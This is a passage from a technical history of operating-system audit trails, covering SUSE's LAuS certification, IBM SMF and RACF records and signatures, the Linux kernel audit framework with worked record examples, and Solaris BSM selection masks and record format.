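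Deciding what to record was harder for ioctl, a system call that device drivers use for miscellaneous commands. Linux had well over a thousand ioctl commands, some of which shared the same number. The team described its solution as "entirely non-technical". The security target assumed that administrators were trustworthy and stated that the superuser, Linux's administrator account, could do anything, including disabling audit. The team therefore listed only the security-relevant commands that did not need administrative privilege, which made the list manageable but meant that audit recorded less of what administrators did.

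Testing the new system was a large part of the work. In the largest group of new tests for the second certificate, the team had to show that LAuS correctly recorded every security-relevant system call and behaved as CAPP required when disk space ran low.

The evaluated configuration nevertheless contained a known weakness. LAuS and the kernel each read a file's name from the program's memory at separate times, so another process sharing that memory could change the name between the two reads and make the audit record wrong. Shankar and colleagues wrote that even a theoretical way to bypass the audit was unacceptable under CAPP. They added checks to detect the problem, but the checks slowed the system and introduced many bugs. The evaluated configuration had these checks switched off, and the vulnerability assessment documented the remaining risk as minimal.

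### Whether certification rewards the feature or its use

Like a C2 rating, a Common Criteria certificate does not show that any buyer turns auditing on. The design of LAuS lends this objection some support. The team wanted the code to add no overhead on machines where the administrator had not configured auditing, and gave lower priority to speed on machines that did use it. This was sensible for a general-purpose product, but it also suited customers who needed the certificate and had no plans to read an audit trail.

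Certification did cause SUSE to build an audit facility that sites could then use. The evidence for this is good, since Shankar and colleagues state that they implemented LAuS to obtain the certificate, and the login user ID meets a specific CAPP requirement. The process also improved code outside the audit system. A hardware test written for the evaluation led developers to a fault in memory separation on one IBM platform, and the team fixed many bugs in the login modules. Shankar and colleagues worked for the sponsor and the developer, so they had an interest in presenting certification as worthwhile, but these are concrete changes to the product.

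It is less clear that Linux would have lacked auditing without certification. Large customers might have demanded it anyway, and mainline Linux later adopted different audit code. The case for certification is therefore strongest as an explanation of how SUSE came to build an audit system quickly, and it doesn't answer the objection about use. The case also depends on the profile in force. CAPP led SUSE to build event selection, search tools and a response to a full disk as well as a recorder, whereas the audit-class requirement in NIAP's profile would lead a vendor in the same position to build only the recorder.

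## Mainframe audit records: SMF and RACF

IBM mainframes were recording which jobs used which files more than a decade before the Orange Book required an audit trail. IBM built the recording software, System Management Facilities (SMF), largely so customers could account for computer time. SMF is still part of z/OS, IBM's current mainframe operating system, and also stores the security records of IBM's access-control product, the Resource Access Control Facility (RACF).

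### From job accounting to security

SMF first appeared in July 1969, in Release 18 of OS/360, an ancestor of z/OS. According to MXG Newsletter's *The History of SMF* (1989), that release wrote 13 types of record, covering details such as the processor time and devices each job had used. The June 1970 release had 21 types, including records of individual data sets, the mainframe term for files.

IBM's *Planning for System Management Facilities* (1969) states that SMF records the activity of all user data sets, so that a customer can report which ones each job used. This was useful for security as well as billing because the operating system wrote the record. A program could not hide its file use by skipping a logging routine, as the subverted payroll program could.

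IBM's *Resource Access Control Facility (RACF) Auditor's Guide* (1984) shows that RACF was logging security events through SMF by then. *Introduction to SMF*, a page in IBM's current z/OS manuals, still lists an accounting task, billing users, first among SMF's uses and maintaining system security last.

### One refused request, step by step

Suppose the user RORTIZ runs a program that tries to read the data set PAYROLL.SALARIES without permission.

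1. The z/OS code that opens data sets asks RACF for a decision. RACF finds the profile for PAYROLL.SALARIES, which sets out who may use the data set and at what level, and refuses the request.
2. RACF checks whether its settings call for a log entry. They may cover this data set, this user or all data sets.
3. If they do, RACF builds a type 80 record and passes it to SMF.
4. SMF adds the date, the time and the system's identifier, and places the record in a buffer in memory.
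5. SMF writes the buffered records to disk when it has enough to fill a block or when a time limit expires.

IBM's *Record type 80* describes the record's layout. An event code identifies what happened, such as an attempt to use a resource, and a qualifier gives details such as the outcome. The record also has fields for the user and the group the user was connected to. If the user is not defined to RACF, the user field contains the job's name, so it does not always identify a person. Variable sections at the end hold further details, such as the name of the data set.

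The record's timestamp, in hundredths of a second, shows when the record moved to the SMF buffer, slightly after the request. IBM (2011) explains that SMF supplies the date, time and system identifier for record types 1 to 127. The program that creates the record fills in those fields for types 128 to 255, which customers can define for their own programs. A type 80 record's timestamp therefore resembles the trusted fields of the systemd journal, while the timestamp in a customer-defined record is only as reliable as the program that wrote it.

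The time limit in step 5 affects how long a record stays in memory, where a crash could destroy it. A sample configuration from SHARE, a user group for IBM mainframe customers, sets the limit to 30 minutes, so on a quiet system the record of RORTIZ's attempt could stay in memory that long.

SMF originally wrote all its records to data sets with names beginning SYS1.MAN, in order of arrival. When one fills up, SMF switches to the next empty one, and most sites then run a job that copies out the records and clears the full data set. From z/OS 1.9 on, SMF can also write to log streams, which are managed by the z/OS component System Logger. A log stream can combine records from several linked mainframes, and a site can send different record types to different streams. IBM introduced this option partly because busy systems were creating records faster than SMF could write them to the SYS1.MAN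 data sets. If its buffers fill up, SMF either discards new records or halts the system, depending on the site's settings.

### The main record types

An investigator would usually combine type 80 records with records of several other types. The table draws on IBM's 1969 planning manual, IBM's *SMF records* and RSH Consulting's *RACF Monitoring & Reporting* (2019), a presentation by a firm that specialises in RACF.

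| Type | Contents |
|---|---|
| 7 | Notice that SMF has lost data |
| 14 and 15 | Data sets that a program opened for reading (14) or for writing or updating (15) |
| 17 and 18 | Data sets that a program deleted (17) or renamed (18) |
| 30 | Work by jobs, interactive sessions and started tasks, including when each began and ended |
| 80 | Events that RACF logged |
| 81 | RACF's initialisation at system startup |
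| 83 | Further security records, including some from directory and web server software |
| 92 | File system activity |

The accounting records and RACF's records cover different parts of the same activity. SMF writes a type 14 record when a program closes a data set or reaches the end of a disk or tape volume. RORTIZ's program never opened PAYROLL.SALARIES, so SMF wrote no type 14 record, and only RACF can record the attempt. If RORTIZ had been allowed to read the data set, SMF would have written a type 14 record even if RACF had not been set to log successful reads, unless the site had switched off type 14 records.

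### Who chooses what RACF logs

RACF logs some events regardless of its settings. IBM's *z/OS Security Server RACF Auditor's Guide* (2016) lists them:

- every failed attempt to verify a user's identity;
- every use of SETROPTS, the command that sets RACF's system-wide options, or of RVARY, which can deactivate RACF;
- every access that the console operator grants while RACF is inactive;
- a few narrower cases, such as an unauthorised attempt to mount a file system.

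RACF never logs five commands that list or search its profiles, because IBM does not consider a record of them essential to security. This choice is questionable, since an intruder with the authority to run these commands could find out who has access to what without leaving a type 80 record.

Between these extremes, the resource owner and the auditor share control. The owner of PAYROLL.SALARIES can choose to log successful accesses, failed accesses, both or neither, and can set the level of access that triggers a record, such as reading or updating. The auditor, a user with the AUDITOR attribute, can add to the owner's choices but cannot change them. If the owner has switched off all logging for the data set, the auditor can still use the GLOBALAUDIT option to have RACF record failed reads.

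The auditor can also set RACF to log everything a particular user does, all changes to profiles, or all commands that security administrators issue. Another option logs each access that RACF allowed only because the user had the OPERATIONS attribute, which gives maintenance staff broad access to data.

The system-wide LOGOPTIONS setting can override the owner's choice for a whole class of resources. ALWAYS records every attempt to access them, and NEVER suppresses logging for the class. RACF logs the SETROPTS command needed to set NEVER, but it logs changes to profiles only if the auditor has asked for it, so an owner's decision to switch off logging for a single data set may go unrecorded.

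Even a complete set of type 80 records can identify the wrong person. When an administrator resets a password, RACF normally makes the user choose a new one at the next login, after which only the user should know it. With the NOEXPIRED option, the user can keep the password the administrator chose, so both people know it. IBM's guide warns auditors that later records under that user's name may then show the administrator's actions. If RACF logged the reset, an investigator can check the record to see whether the administrator used the option.

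### Where code can suppress a record

An exit is a point at which IBM's code calls a routine written by the customer. The 1969 version of SMF called one just before it wrote the record for a finished job or job step. The routine could change the record or tell SMF not to write it. Customers needed this flexibility for their own accounting systems, but in an audit trail it lets locally written code falsify a record before SMF stores it.

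RACF calls a similar exit after it checks access to a resource. The customer's routine can force RACF to log the access or prevent it from logging. IBM cites a common system library as a good reason to suppress logging, because programs read it constantly and the records would add volume but little information. IBM's 1984 guide described this exit and gave the same example.

These exit routines belong to the trusted computing base in the Orange Book's sense, because the audit trail is correct only if they are. However, a customer may write or change them after the product's evaluation. Under the 2016 guide, auditors should find out what such routines do. The Data Security Monitor, a reporting program supplied with RACF, includes a report on the exits in use, but an auditor would still have to examine their code to know which records they suppress.

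In May 2026, a customer complained on the IBM Ideas Portal that a program asking RACF to verify a user can suppress the record of that verification, so administrators cannot guarantee that every authentication appears in the trail (*RACF*, 2026). The customer asked for a system-wide option to override the program's choice, and IBM marked the request "Future consideration". Type 30 records partly compensate because they show when jobs and interactive sessions begin. They are less useful for a server program that checks passwords itself, since it does not start a new job for each user.

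### How SMF signs records

Copying and sorting SMF data after it is recorded gives people more chances to alter it. A site may extract records from several systems, merge them and store the result for years. Someone with permission to rewrite one of those copies could remove the record of RORTIZ's attempt without changing RACF or the original log.

Digital signatures, which IBM introduced with z/OS 2.2 in 2015, make such changes detectable. A hash function reduces data of any length to a short value that changes if the data changes. SMF computes this value and encrypts it with a private key to make a signature. A validation program recomputes the hash from the stored records, uses the matching public key to recover the original value from the signature, and compares the two.

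Sofia (2015), in *SMF Digital Signatures in z/OS 2.2*, describes how SMF applies this to a continuous flow of records:

1. As SMF sends each block of records to the log stream, it hashes every record and maintains a running hash for each record type and subtype.
2. From time to time, SMF signs the running hash and writes a group signature to the log stream.
3. At a regular interval set by the site, SMF signs all the data hashed since the previous interval and writes an interval signature.

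SMF stores both kinds of signature in type 2 records, with subtype 1 for groups and subtype 2 for intervals. Type 2 previously served only as a header marking the start of copied SMF data. The signature records also contain the number of records covered, the start and end times, and the hashing and signature methods. SHARE's *SMF Digital Signatures in z/OS 2.2*, an August 2015 conference abstract, adds that SMF chains the signatures of successive blocks, so validation can detect the removal of whole blocks as well as changes to single records.

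Sofia's sample validation report shows how the layers work together. It covers two one-hour intervals in which SMF wrote 60 type 128 records and signed them in ten groups. If someone deletes one of these records, its group's hash and count no longer match. If they delete a whole group together with its signature, the interval signature still covers the missing records, so validation of the interval fails. If they delete a complete interval from the middle of a longer series, the times in the remaining interval signatures are no longer consecutive.

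Deletion at the end of the data is harder to detect because there is no later signature to compare. The validation program reports it only if the last interval signature does not match the end time the analyst requested, so the analyst has to know what period the data should cover.

### What validation can establish

The site must keep the signatures with the records, in the original order. The program that copies records out of a log stream and the program that validates the signatures both discard the signatures unless the operator specifies the NOSIGSTRIP option. If a site has relied on this default, missing signatures in an old file are therefore not evidence of tampering.

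Validation can fail even when nobody has tampered with the records. The validation program stops at the first error, and someone then has to examine the data to find the cause. IBM's *OA57046*, a 2019 software fix, addressed one cause unrelated to tampering. SMF could put signature data from before and after midnight into the same block, and the copying program selected data by block. A file for one day could therefore contain the wrong signature data and fail validation with an error that can also mean records are missing.

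The signatures cover only what reaches the log stream. Validation can still succeed if RACF's exit has suppressed a record or SMF has discarded it because the buffers were full. Anyone who can sign with the private key can also alter a file and create new signatures that pass validation.

The original SMF signatures use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive the private key from the public one and forge signatures without access to the mainframe. From z/OS 2.4 on the z15 mainframe, SMF can therefore add a second signature using CRYSTALS-Dilithium, an algorithm that rests on a different mathematical problem and is meant to resist quantum attacks. According to SHARE, SMF puts both signatures in the same type 2 record, and a site can validate the older one alone or both together. The second signature matters most for records that a site expects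 to rely on many years later.

### How many sites sign their records

Few sites were signing SMF records in 2019, according to the small amount of evidence available. RSH Consulting's *RACF Survey 94* (2019) received 41 answers about how production systems stored SMF data:

| Where the site wrote SMF records | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets only | 20 | 48.8% |
| Data sets on some systems, log streams on others, or both | 8 | 19.5% |
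| Log streams on all systems | 13 | 31.7% |

SMF can sign records only when it writes them to a log stream, so almost half of these sites could not use signatures. Of the 21 sites that used log streams, 4 had turned signing on, which is 19 per cent of that group and just under 10 per cent of all respondents. Sites that take part in a RACF consultancy's survey may pay more attention to security than most. There seem to be no newer public figures, so uptake may have changed considerably since.

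The work involved is a plausible reason why sites left signing off, though the survey did not ask. A site that still uses data sets must first move to log streams. It must then create keys, change its copying jobs so that they keep the signatures, and schedule validation. In *Signed SMF Records* (2024) on the IBM Ideas Portal, a customer objected that validation meant reading all the data a second time and asked IBM to make the copying program check the signatures as it copied records out of the log stream. Another user pointed out that this check would not detect changes made to the records after they were copied to the new file. IBM declined to consider the request.

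Signing can also cause problems with other security software. Broadcom's *VERY HIGH consumption of SMF CPU and SMF records 80 AFTER IPL* describes a problem with Top Secret, a competitor to RACF that also writes type 80 records. When a site turned on signing at system startup, the number of these records rose from about 1,000 an hour to millions. Broadcom traced the events to calls from SMF itself. Its remedy was for the customer to write an exit that suppressed the records, so the site had to filter its audit trail to use signing.

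### What accounting gave security, and what it did not

SMF is useful for security because its accounting purpose gave it very broad coverage. A billing system has to include every job, whereas a security system may record only the users and files that someone has already decided to watch. If a theft of data from PAYROLL.SALARIES is discovered months later, an investigator can search the type 14 records for every job that read the data set, even if its owner never asked RACF to log successful reads.

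Accounting also gave IBM and its customers a financial reason to keep the records reliable. By the mid-1970s, SMF was slowing down large systems, and customers blamed accounting problems for their reluctance to move to a newer operating system. IBM's August 1977 design document for a rewrite of SMF, quoted in the MXG Newsletter article, called the data critical and made minimising losses a priority. The work took 12 people between eighteen months and two years, four times the original estimate. RACF could then use the improved recorder without IBM having to justify the cost on security grounds.

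Accounting data was not dependable evidence of who was responsible. The 1969 job record took its accounting details from statements submitted with the job, so a user could give false details unless the site had written a routine to check them. An account number is enough to bill a department, but several people may share it. Holding individuals accountable depended on RACF, which verified each user's identity and added it to its own records.

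The early design also gave the records little protection from the people who ran the machine. A site could suppress SMF records at startup, and the customer's accounting routine could rewrite them. This was reasonable when the customer owned the accounts and was their only reader. But an audit trail may be needed as evidence against the customer's own staff, and SMF had no built-in signatures until 46 years after its first release.

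IBM left most of the analysis to customers as well. It designed a program to report on SMF data but dropped it from the specification in June 1969. Customers wrote their own reports or bought software. In 1980, James Anderson studied how to find misuse in SMF data. Many sites now examine the security records routinely. In RSH Consulting's *RACF Survey 079 SMF Unload* (2018), 33 of 45 respondents used extracted SMF records for security monitoring and reporting, and 29 of those 33 extracted them every day or every weekday.

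## How the Linux kernel produces an audit record

The Linux kernel collects details of a system call while executing it, then determines at the end whether to turn them into audit records. Rik Faith, a programmer at Red Hat, proposed this design in March 2004, two months after SUSE's LAuS helped win a CAPP certificate. Unlike LAuS, which was an addition to SUSE's own kernel, Faith's code went into the standard Linux kernel, and Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu all ship versions of it today.

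### Faith's patch and the certified alternative

Faith (2004), in *[PATCH][RFC] Light-weight Auditing Framework*, set two main goals for the patch (a proposed change to the kernel's code), which were to audit system calls with as little overhead as possible and to avoid duplicating the work of SELinux. SELinux is a security module, an optional part of the kernel that attaches labels to programs and files and adds access checks based on a policy written in terms of those labels. Faith's framework could run without SELinux, but Faith did not design it to meet CAPP without another security component.

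The patch had two parts. The first was a general logging service that any part of the kernel could use to send records to a program outside it. The second audited system calls, and administrators could turn it off. If SELinux refused an access, it could send its own record through the logging service, and the system call auditing would add details of the call in progress. *The lightweight auditing framework* (2004), an article on the Linux news site LWN, nevertheless suggested that the patch's real purpose was to audit system calls.

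On the day Faith posted the patch, the kernel developer Christoph Hellwig asked why Faith had not used LAuS, the framework by SUSE's Olaf Kirch, which was already in production and certified. Hellwig, who had not yet looked at the code, said that whether standard Linux should audit system calls at all was a separate question.

Faith (2004) replied on the kernel mailing list that the two projects had different goals. LAuS included detailed information about the parameters and meaning of each system call. Faith's patch left this out, so it changed less of the kernel and would take less work to maintain. But its language for choosing which calls to audit was very simple, and Faith acknowledged that it was not enough for certification. Faith assumed that anyone seeking a certificate would run SELinux or something similar, which would make the finer decisions. Faith also wanted a framework that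 developers could use for other purposes, such as debugging.

The two designs had more in common than this exchange suggests. Faith's updated patch, *[PATCH] Light-weight Auditing Framework* (2004), credits Kirch's code as the source of its method for intercepting system calls. Later contributors added much of what Faith had left out. The header of *auditsc.c*, a kernel source file that Faith began, credits developers at IBM and Hewlett-Packard with richer rules, more information about files, and security labels needed for another certification profile. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* now describes the framework as CAPP-compliant. Hellwig's question was fair, because the simpler system eventually took on the same job as LAuS.

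### From the system call to the disk

Suppose the user rortiz types `cat /payroll/salaries`, a command to display the salary file, which only root (Linux's superuser) may read. If auditing is on and a rule covers the file, the attempt produces records as follows:

1. The shell, which reads typed commands, creates a new process for the program cat. The kernel checks a list of task rules that can exempt a new process from auditing, for example by user or group. If none applies, it gives the process an audit context, which is a block of memory for notes on its current system call, and sets an audit flag.
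2. The program asks the kernel to open the file. The kernel's entry code tests the flag and calls the audit code, which notes the time, the number of the system call and its first four arguments. A process without the flag skips this work.
3. The kernel copies the file's name from the program's memory into its own and looks up the file. The audit code keeps the kernel's copy of the name. It also notes the number of the disk and the inode number, which identifies the file on that disk.
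4. The kernel checks the file's permissions and refuses the request.
5. Before returning to the program, the kernel compares the context, which now includes the outcome, with its exit rules. One matches, so the kernel turns the notes into records.
6. The kernel puts the records in a queue in memory. By default the queue can hold 64 entries, and the administrator's settings determine what happens when it is full.
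7. The kernel sends the records to auditd, a background program, over netlink, a channel for messages between the kernel and other programs. If auditd is not running, they go to the system's ordinary log.
8. auditd adds the records to a file, normally `/var/log/audit/audit.log`.

Keeping the kernel's copy of the name in step 3 avoids the known weakness in LAuS, which read the name from the program's memory a second time. It also avoids making another copy.

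The record omits any file name that the kernel never looks up. In Faith's example, an ordinary user calls chroot with the name "foo". Chroot changes the directory that a process treats as the top of the file system, and only a privileged user may call it. The kernel therefore refuses the call before looking up "foo", and the record omits the name. Today's record includes the call's arguments, which Faith's first version did not, but for a file name the argument is only the memory address where the program stored the name.

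The kernel normally collects details about a system call even if no audit rule is likely to match, because another component may need them. According to the kernel documentation page *__audit_syscall_entry*, the kernel writes the record at the end of the call if a rule requires it or another part of the kernel has requested it. When SELinux denies access to a file, the kernel can therefore record a full description of the system call even if no rule covers that file.

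The records for one event may reach auditd separately, so each carries a time and a serial number that are the same for every record of that event. Programs that read the log use this pair to group the records. Faith considered storing the records until the system call finished, but that could delay the report of a serious error, or lose it if the system halted.

The kernel may not be applying any system-call rules even when auditd is running. According to Ubuntu's manual for auditctl, the command that manages audit rules, many systems install the default rule `never,task`. It exempts every new process at step 1 to save a small amount of processing time. If an administrator adds a rule for the salary file without removing this default, the new rule will produce no records.

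### One rule and its four records

This command adds a rule for the salary file:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/payroll/salaries -F perm=rwa -F key=salaries
```

With `always,exit`, the kernel checks the rule at the end of a system call and writes a record if the rest of the rule matches. The kernel uses the first rule that matches, so an earlier matching `never` rule would suppress the record. The `path` field names the file, which the kernel then tracks by inode number. The `key` field is a label that investigators can search for.

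The `perm` field covers opening the file to read or write it and changing its attributes, such as its permissions. The kernel checks which kind of access the program requested when it opened the file, not each later read or write, because recording those calls would overwhelm the log.

The `arch` field limits the rule to 64-bit system calls. Many Linux machines also run 32-bit programs, whose system calls have different numbers, so Ubuntu's manual recommends a second rule with `arch=b32`. Without it, someone could read the file with a 32-bit program and leave no record under this key.

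Rules also slow the system down. The kernel evaluates system-call rules for every program on the machine, but checks rules for a particular file or directory only on calls that involve files. The older `-w` option for writing file rules still works, but Ubuntu's manual describes it as deprecated because of poor performance.

The attempt by rortiz would produce four records like these. The values are invented, and some fields are missing to save space:

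```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773312127.318:24287): arch=c000003e syscall=2
  success=no exit=-13 a0=7ffd3b1c6a41 a1=0 items=1 ppid=4090 pid=4127
  auid=1004 uid=1004 euid=1004 tty=pts0 ses=7 comm="cat"
  exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="salaries"
type=CWD msg=audit(1773312127.318:24287): cwd="/home/rortiz"
type=PATH msg=audit(1773312127.318:24287): item=0
  name="/payroll/salaries" inode=52871 dev=fd:00 mode=0100600 ouid=0
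type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1773312127.318:24287):
  proctitle=636174002F706179726F6C6C2F73616C6172696573
```

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains the fields. All four records have the same time and serial number (24287) in brackets. The time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:42:07 UTC on 12 March 2026.

The SYSCALL record describes the request. The value `c000003e` is the code for a 64-bit x86 processor, and system call 2 on that processor opens a file. Argument `a0` is the address of the file name, and `a1=0` means the program asked only to read. The call failed with error 13, "permission denied". The shell, process 4090, had started the process that made the call, number 4127. The user fields all contain 1004, rortiz's user ID. The remaining fields identify the terminal, the login session, the program and the rule's key.

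The CWD record gives the program's working directory. If rortiz had typed only `salaries` while in `/payroll`, an investigator would need this directory to work out the file's full path.

The PATH record describes the file. The file's owner is user 0, which is root, and the last three digits of the mode, 600, mean that only the owner may read or change it, so the kernel refused the request.

The PROCTITLE record contains the command line, here `cat /payroll/salaries`, in hexadecimal. The encoding prevents a user from interfering with log-reading software, for instance by including text in a command that looks like another audit record. The kernel prints at most 128 bytes, so the end of a long command may be missing. The ausearch tool finds all the records for an event and converts the numbers and codes to readable text.

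### How the login user ID survives su and sudo

Suppose rortiz tries again with `sudo cat /payroll/salaries`. The sudo program runs a command under another account, normally root, if the system's configuration allows it. The request now succeeds, and these fields of the SYSCALL record show who made it:

| Field | First attempt | With sudo |
|---|---|---|
| `success` | no | yes |
| `uid` (account the process runs under) | 1004 | 0 |
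| `auid` (login user ID) | 1004 | 1004 |
| `ses` (login session) | 7 | 7 |

Without the login user ID, which LAuS also used, the second record would show only that root had read the file. In Faith's patch, the kernel copies the ID into each new process's audit context and keeps it when clearing the notes from the previous system call. An investigator can therefore distinguish between administrators who log in under their own names and then use su to become root.

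A rule can also test the login user ID. An example rule in Ubuntu's manual records root's access to files in users' home directories when the login user ID differs from the file owner's ID. It can record an administrator reading a colleague's files as root without recording the administrator's work as root on their own files.

The login user ID is most useful when a chain of processes leads back to a login. A service that starts with the machine has no login user ID, which appears in the log as 4294967295, the largest unsigned 32-bit number. If rortiz asks such a service to read the salary file, the record shows the service's account and an unset login user ID, so it doesn't identify rortiz. The payroll program that serves many clerks would have the same problem.

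A process with the privilege to control auditing can also change a login user ID after the login software has set it. The option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents this, but Ubuntu's manual warns that it can cause problems in some containers. For example, if a container inherits the ID of the administrator who started it, login software inside it may be unable to set a new ID for each person who logs in.

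### Locking the configuration until reboot

An intruder with root privileges could delete the rule for the salary file, read the file and restore the rule. The command `auditctl -e 2` is meant to prevent this by locking the audit configuration. Until the machine restarts, the kernel refuses and records any attempt to change the rules. Administrators put the command at the end of the rules file, because the kernel would refuse any rules that followed it.

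*Ensure the audit configuration is immutable*, from the security company Tenable, says that a restart is required to change the rules because users would probably notice it, which could alert administrators. This is plausible on a server that people use all day, but an intruder would attract less attention on a machine that restarts every night. The lock also makes legitimate changes to the rules harder, and it does not stop an intruder from deleting the log file.

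Until May 2026, the lock on audit rules did not block two commands that change which parts of the file system a directory rule covers. A process with the privilege to control auditing could use them to change what a locked configuration covered. Sergio Correia submitted a four-line fix, which Moore (2026), the maintainer of the kernel's audit code, accepted for Linux 7.1.

Rules can also disappear while the lock is on. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* shows a locked system whose log records the kernel removing two file rules. The login user ID in those entries is unset, so the removals probably did not come from an administrator at a terminal. A likely cause is that something deleted or replaced the directory containing the file, which left the kernel with nothing to watch. Software updates and file maintenance can do this even when no one intends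 to weaken the audit.

### Why containers fit the design badly

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine, usually including a separate file tree, process numbers and network connections. The kernel creates these views with namespaces, each covering one kind of resource. Software called a container engine or orchestrator combines namespaces and other kernel features into what its users regard as one container. Briggs (2017) wrote in *RFC(v2): Audit Kernel Container IDs*, "Containers are a userspace concept. The kernel knows nothing of them." The kernel manages the individual parts but has no single object that corresponds to the whole container.

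A server might run twenty containers, each with its own `/payroll/salaries`. The four records above have no field that identifies the container, so an investigator would have to work out which container the event came from. The inode and device numbers may help, but only if the container still exists or someone kept a record of its files. The login user ID often does not help, because processes that an orchestrator starts usually have none.

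The path can also be misleading. The kernel looks up a name that begins with a slash from the process's own root directory, which may differ between containers. Audit records the working directory but not this root. Linux's creator, Torvalds (2026), complained in April that the audit code was "historical and broken" and "can't deal with chroot environments". He considered it a basic mistake to treat the two directories differently, since they serve the same purpose in finding a file.

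Writing a rule for a single container is equally hard. An administrator could add a rule for each of the container's processes, but a new process would run without one until the administrator's software noticed it. In February 2016, Briggs, a developer at Red Hat, mentioned plans to allow a separate auditd for each user namespace. Moore added that on systems with a single auditd, records would better identify the set of namespaces involved.

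The most developed proposal for identifying containers in audit records was the eleventh version of a set of patches (Briggs 2021, *audit*). An orchestrator would write a number to a special file for a container's first process, and the kernel would add that number to later records from the container. Administrators could also write rules that selected events by this number. In Briggs's example, a process labelled 123459 creates a file in `/tmp`, and the event includes an extra record with `contid=123459`.

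Much of the work dealt with cases that a single container number could not cover. Containers can run inside other containers, so the kernel had to record the whole chain of containers and prevent an orchestrator from labelling processes that did not descend from it. Several containers can also share one network namespace. The kernel may not be able to tell which of them an arriving packet is for, so the proposed record lists every container that uses the namespace. The kernel also had to stop a new container from reusing a number that earlier records might still refer to.

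Even if the kernel protected the number from change, its meaning would still depend on the orchestrator. If a compromised orchestrator gave a container the wrong number, the kernel would copy that number into every record for the container. In the Orange Book's terms, the orchestrator would become part of the trusted computing base for this field.

Ubuntu's auditctl manual still lists no field for selecting events by container. In July 2026, Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 03/12] security* proposed a more limited change that would add a namespace's type and number to some records from security modules. The kernel never reuses this number. Moore (2026), in *[PATCH v3 3/12] security* was still asking for changes to the patch in August. An investigator could use the namespace number to connect records, but would still need the orchestrator's own logs to identify the container. The patch would not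 add the number to ordinary file-open records like those for rortiz.

### Maintenance and performance in 2025 and 2026

Changes to the audit code in these two years were mostly small. Moore (2025), in *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20250926*, described two changes for Linux 6.18 that affect what the trail contains. Linux can run several security modules at once, each with its own label for a program or file, and new records can hold the additional labels. The kernel also began to record events by default from fanotify, a facility that lets a program such as a virus scanner allow or refuse access to files. Previously, it recorded these events only if configured to do so. In May 2026, Moore handled a fix for a field that had been wrong in some records since 2008.

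A proposal to make auditing faster caused more disagreement. Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 05/12 for v7.1] vfs fs_struct* reported that audit could noticeably slow down machines with many processors when many processes in the same directory were opening and closing files. Audit records the working directory for each call, and the kernel keeps a count of that directory's users, which the processors have to take turns updating. Long, in *[PATCH v2] audit* argued that such slowdowns mattered more as companies turned auditing on to meet legal and commercial requirements.

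The proposed solution kept a supply of spare references to the directory so that the kernel could update the count less often. Torvalds objected that this spread audit's special treatment of the working directory into general file-system code. Brauner (2026), who maintains that code, agreed that the solution was a hack and withdrew it. Torvalds suggested that audit instead refer to a structure containing both the working directory and the root, which would at least make the missing root available to audit. Moore was willing to consider such a patch, but Moore (2026), in *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20260615*, listed only three small audit patches for Linux 7.2, none of which made this change.

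In the same discussion, Moore (2026) wrote that audit "mostly works and solves real user problems" but that "the design is awful and the implementation is worse". Faith had defended the simpler design partly because it would be easier to maintain, and Moore's criticism suggests that this advantage did not last. It does not show that LAuS would have been easier to maintain over time, since LAuS depended on more details of individual system calls, which developers would have had to keep up to date, and much of the present audit code was written after Faith's patch. Moore has been working on a replacement, but he usually finds only a day or so at a time for it and described progress as "glacially slow".

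## Solaris BSM, OpenBSM and Apple's Endpoint Security

Sun Microsystems had kernel auditing in its Unix systems about twelve years before Faith proposed a framework for Linux. In a blog post, the monitoring company Ennetix (2024) says that Sun's Basic Security Module (BSM) existed by 1992 and met the C2 audit requirement. Apple adopted the design for the Mac in the early 2000s and has since been replacing it with Endpoint Security, which can block an action as well as report it. However, Endpoint Security does not keep an audit trail, and a program needs Apple's permission to use it.

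### Event classes and selection masks

BSM groups hundreds of kinds of event into a few classes. Each event has a line in a file called `audit_event`, and Apple's *audit_event(5)* lists the contents of a line as a number, a name, a description and a class. This is the line for opening a file to read it:

```
72:AUE_OPEN_R:open(2) - read:fr
```

The class `fr` covers file reads, `fd` covers file deletions and `lo` covers logins and logouts. An administrator selects whole classes, prefixing each with a plus sign for successful events only, a minus sign for failures only, or no sign for both. For example, Tenable's *APPL-26-001020*, a copy of a US defence requirement for Macs, uses `-fd` to record failed deletions.

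When a user logs in, the login software works out a selection mask from the system-wide classes S, the classes A that the site always audits for this user, and the classes N that it never audits for them:

mask = (S ∪ A) − N

The kernel stores the mask as two 32-bit numbers, one for successes and one for failures, with one bit per class. Every process the user starts inherits both numbers. When an event ends, the kernel looks up its class and records the event if that class's bit is set in the number for that outcome (success or failure).

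Suppose a site audits `lo` for everyone and adds `-fr` for rortiz. The bit for `lo` is 0x1000 and the bit for `fr` is 0x0001, so rortiz's success number is 0x1000 and failure number is 0x1001. The kernel records rortiz's failed attempts to read the salary file, but not successful ones.

This test is fast but coarse. A mask can't specify a file, as the Linux rule in the previous section could, so a site that cares only about the salary file has to record every failed read by the users it is watching and pick out the relevant ones later. A change to a user's classes also normally takes effect only at that user's next login.

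### Decoding one record

A BSM record is a series of tokens. The first byte of each token identifies its type, which determines the fields that follow. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration*, a manual for a high-security version of Sun's system, describes every type in an appendix. The refused attempt by rortiz could produce the record below, in the version of the format that Macs use. The values are invented, the bytes are in hexadecimal, and optional tokens, such as the one for the file's owner and permissions, are left out.

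| Token | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Header | `14 00000059 0b 0048 0000 69b2987f 0000013e` | 89 bytes in total; format version 11; event 72, opening a file to read; no modifier; 10:42:07.318 UTC on 12 March 2026 |
| Path | `23 0012 2f706179…00` | 18 bytes of text: `/payroll/salaries` and a closing zero |
| Subject | `24 000003ec 000003ec…0000101f…` | Audit user ID 1004; effective user 1004; process 4127; also the groups, real user, session and terminal |
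| Return | `27 0d ffffffff` | Error 13, "permission denied"; return value −1 |
| Trailer | `13 b105 00000059` | A fixed marker, then the length again |

The audit user ID serves the same purpose as the Linux login user ID. The record length in the header lets a program skip records it does not need, and the copy of that length in the trailer lets it read the file backwards from the newest record.

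The Linux records for the same attempt took up about 500 characters, but they also included the program's name and command line. A person can read much of the Linux version directly but needs a tool such as praudit to convert the BSM version to text.

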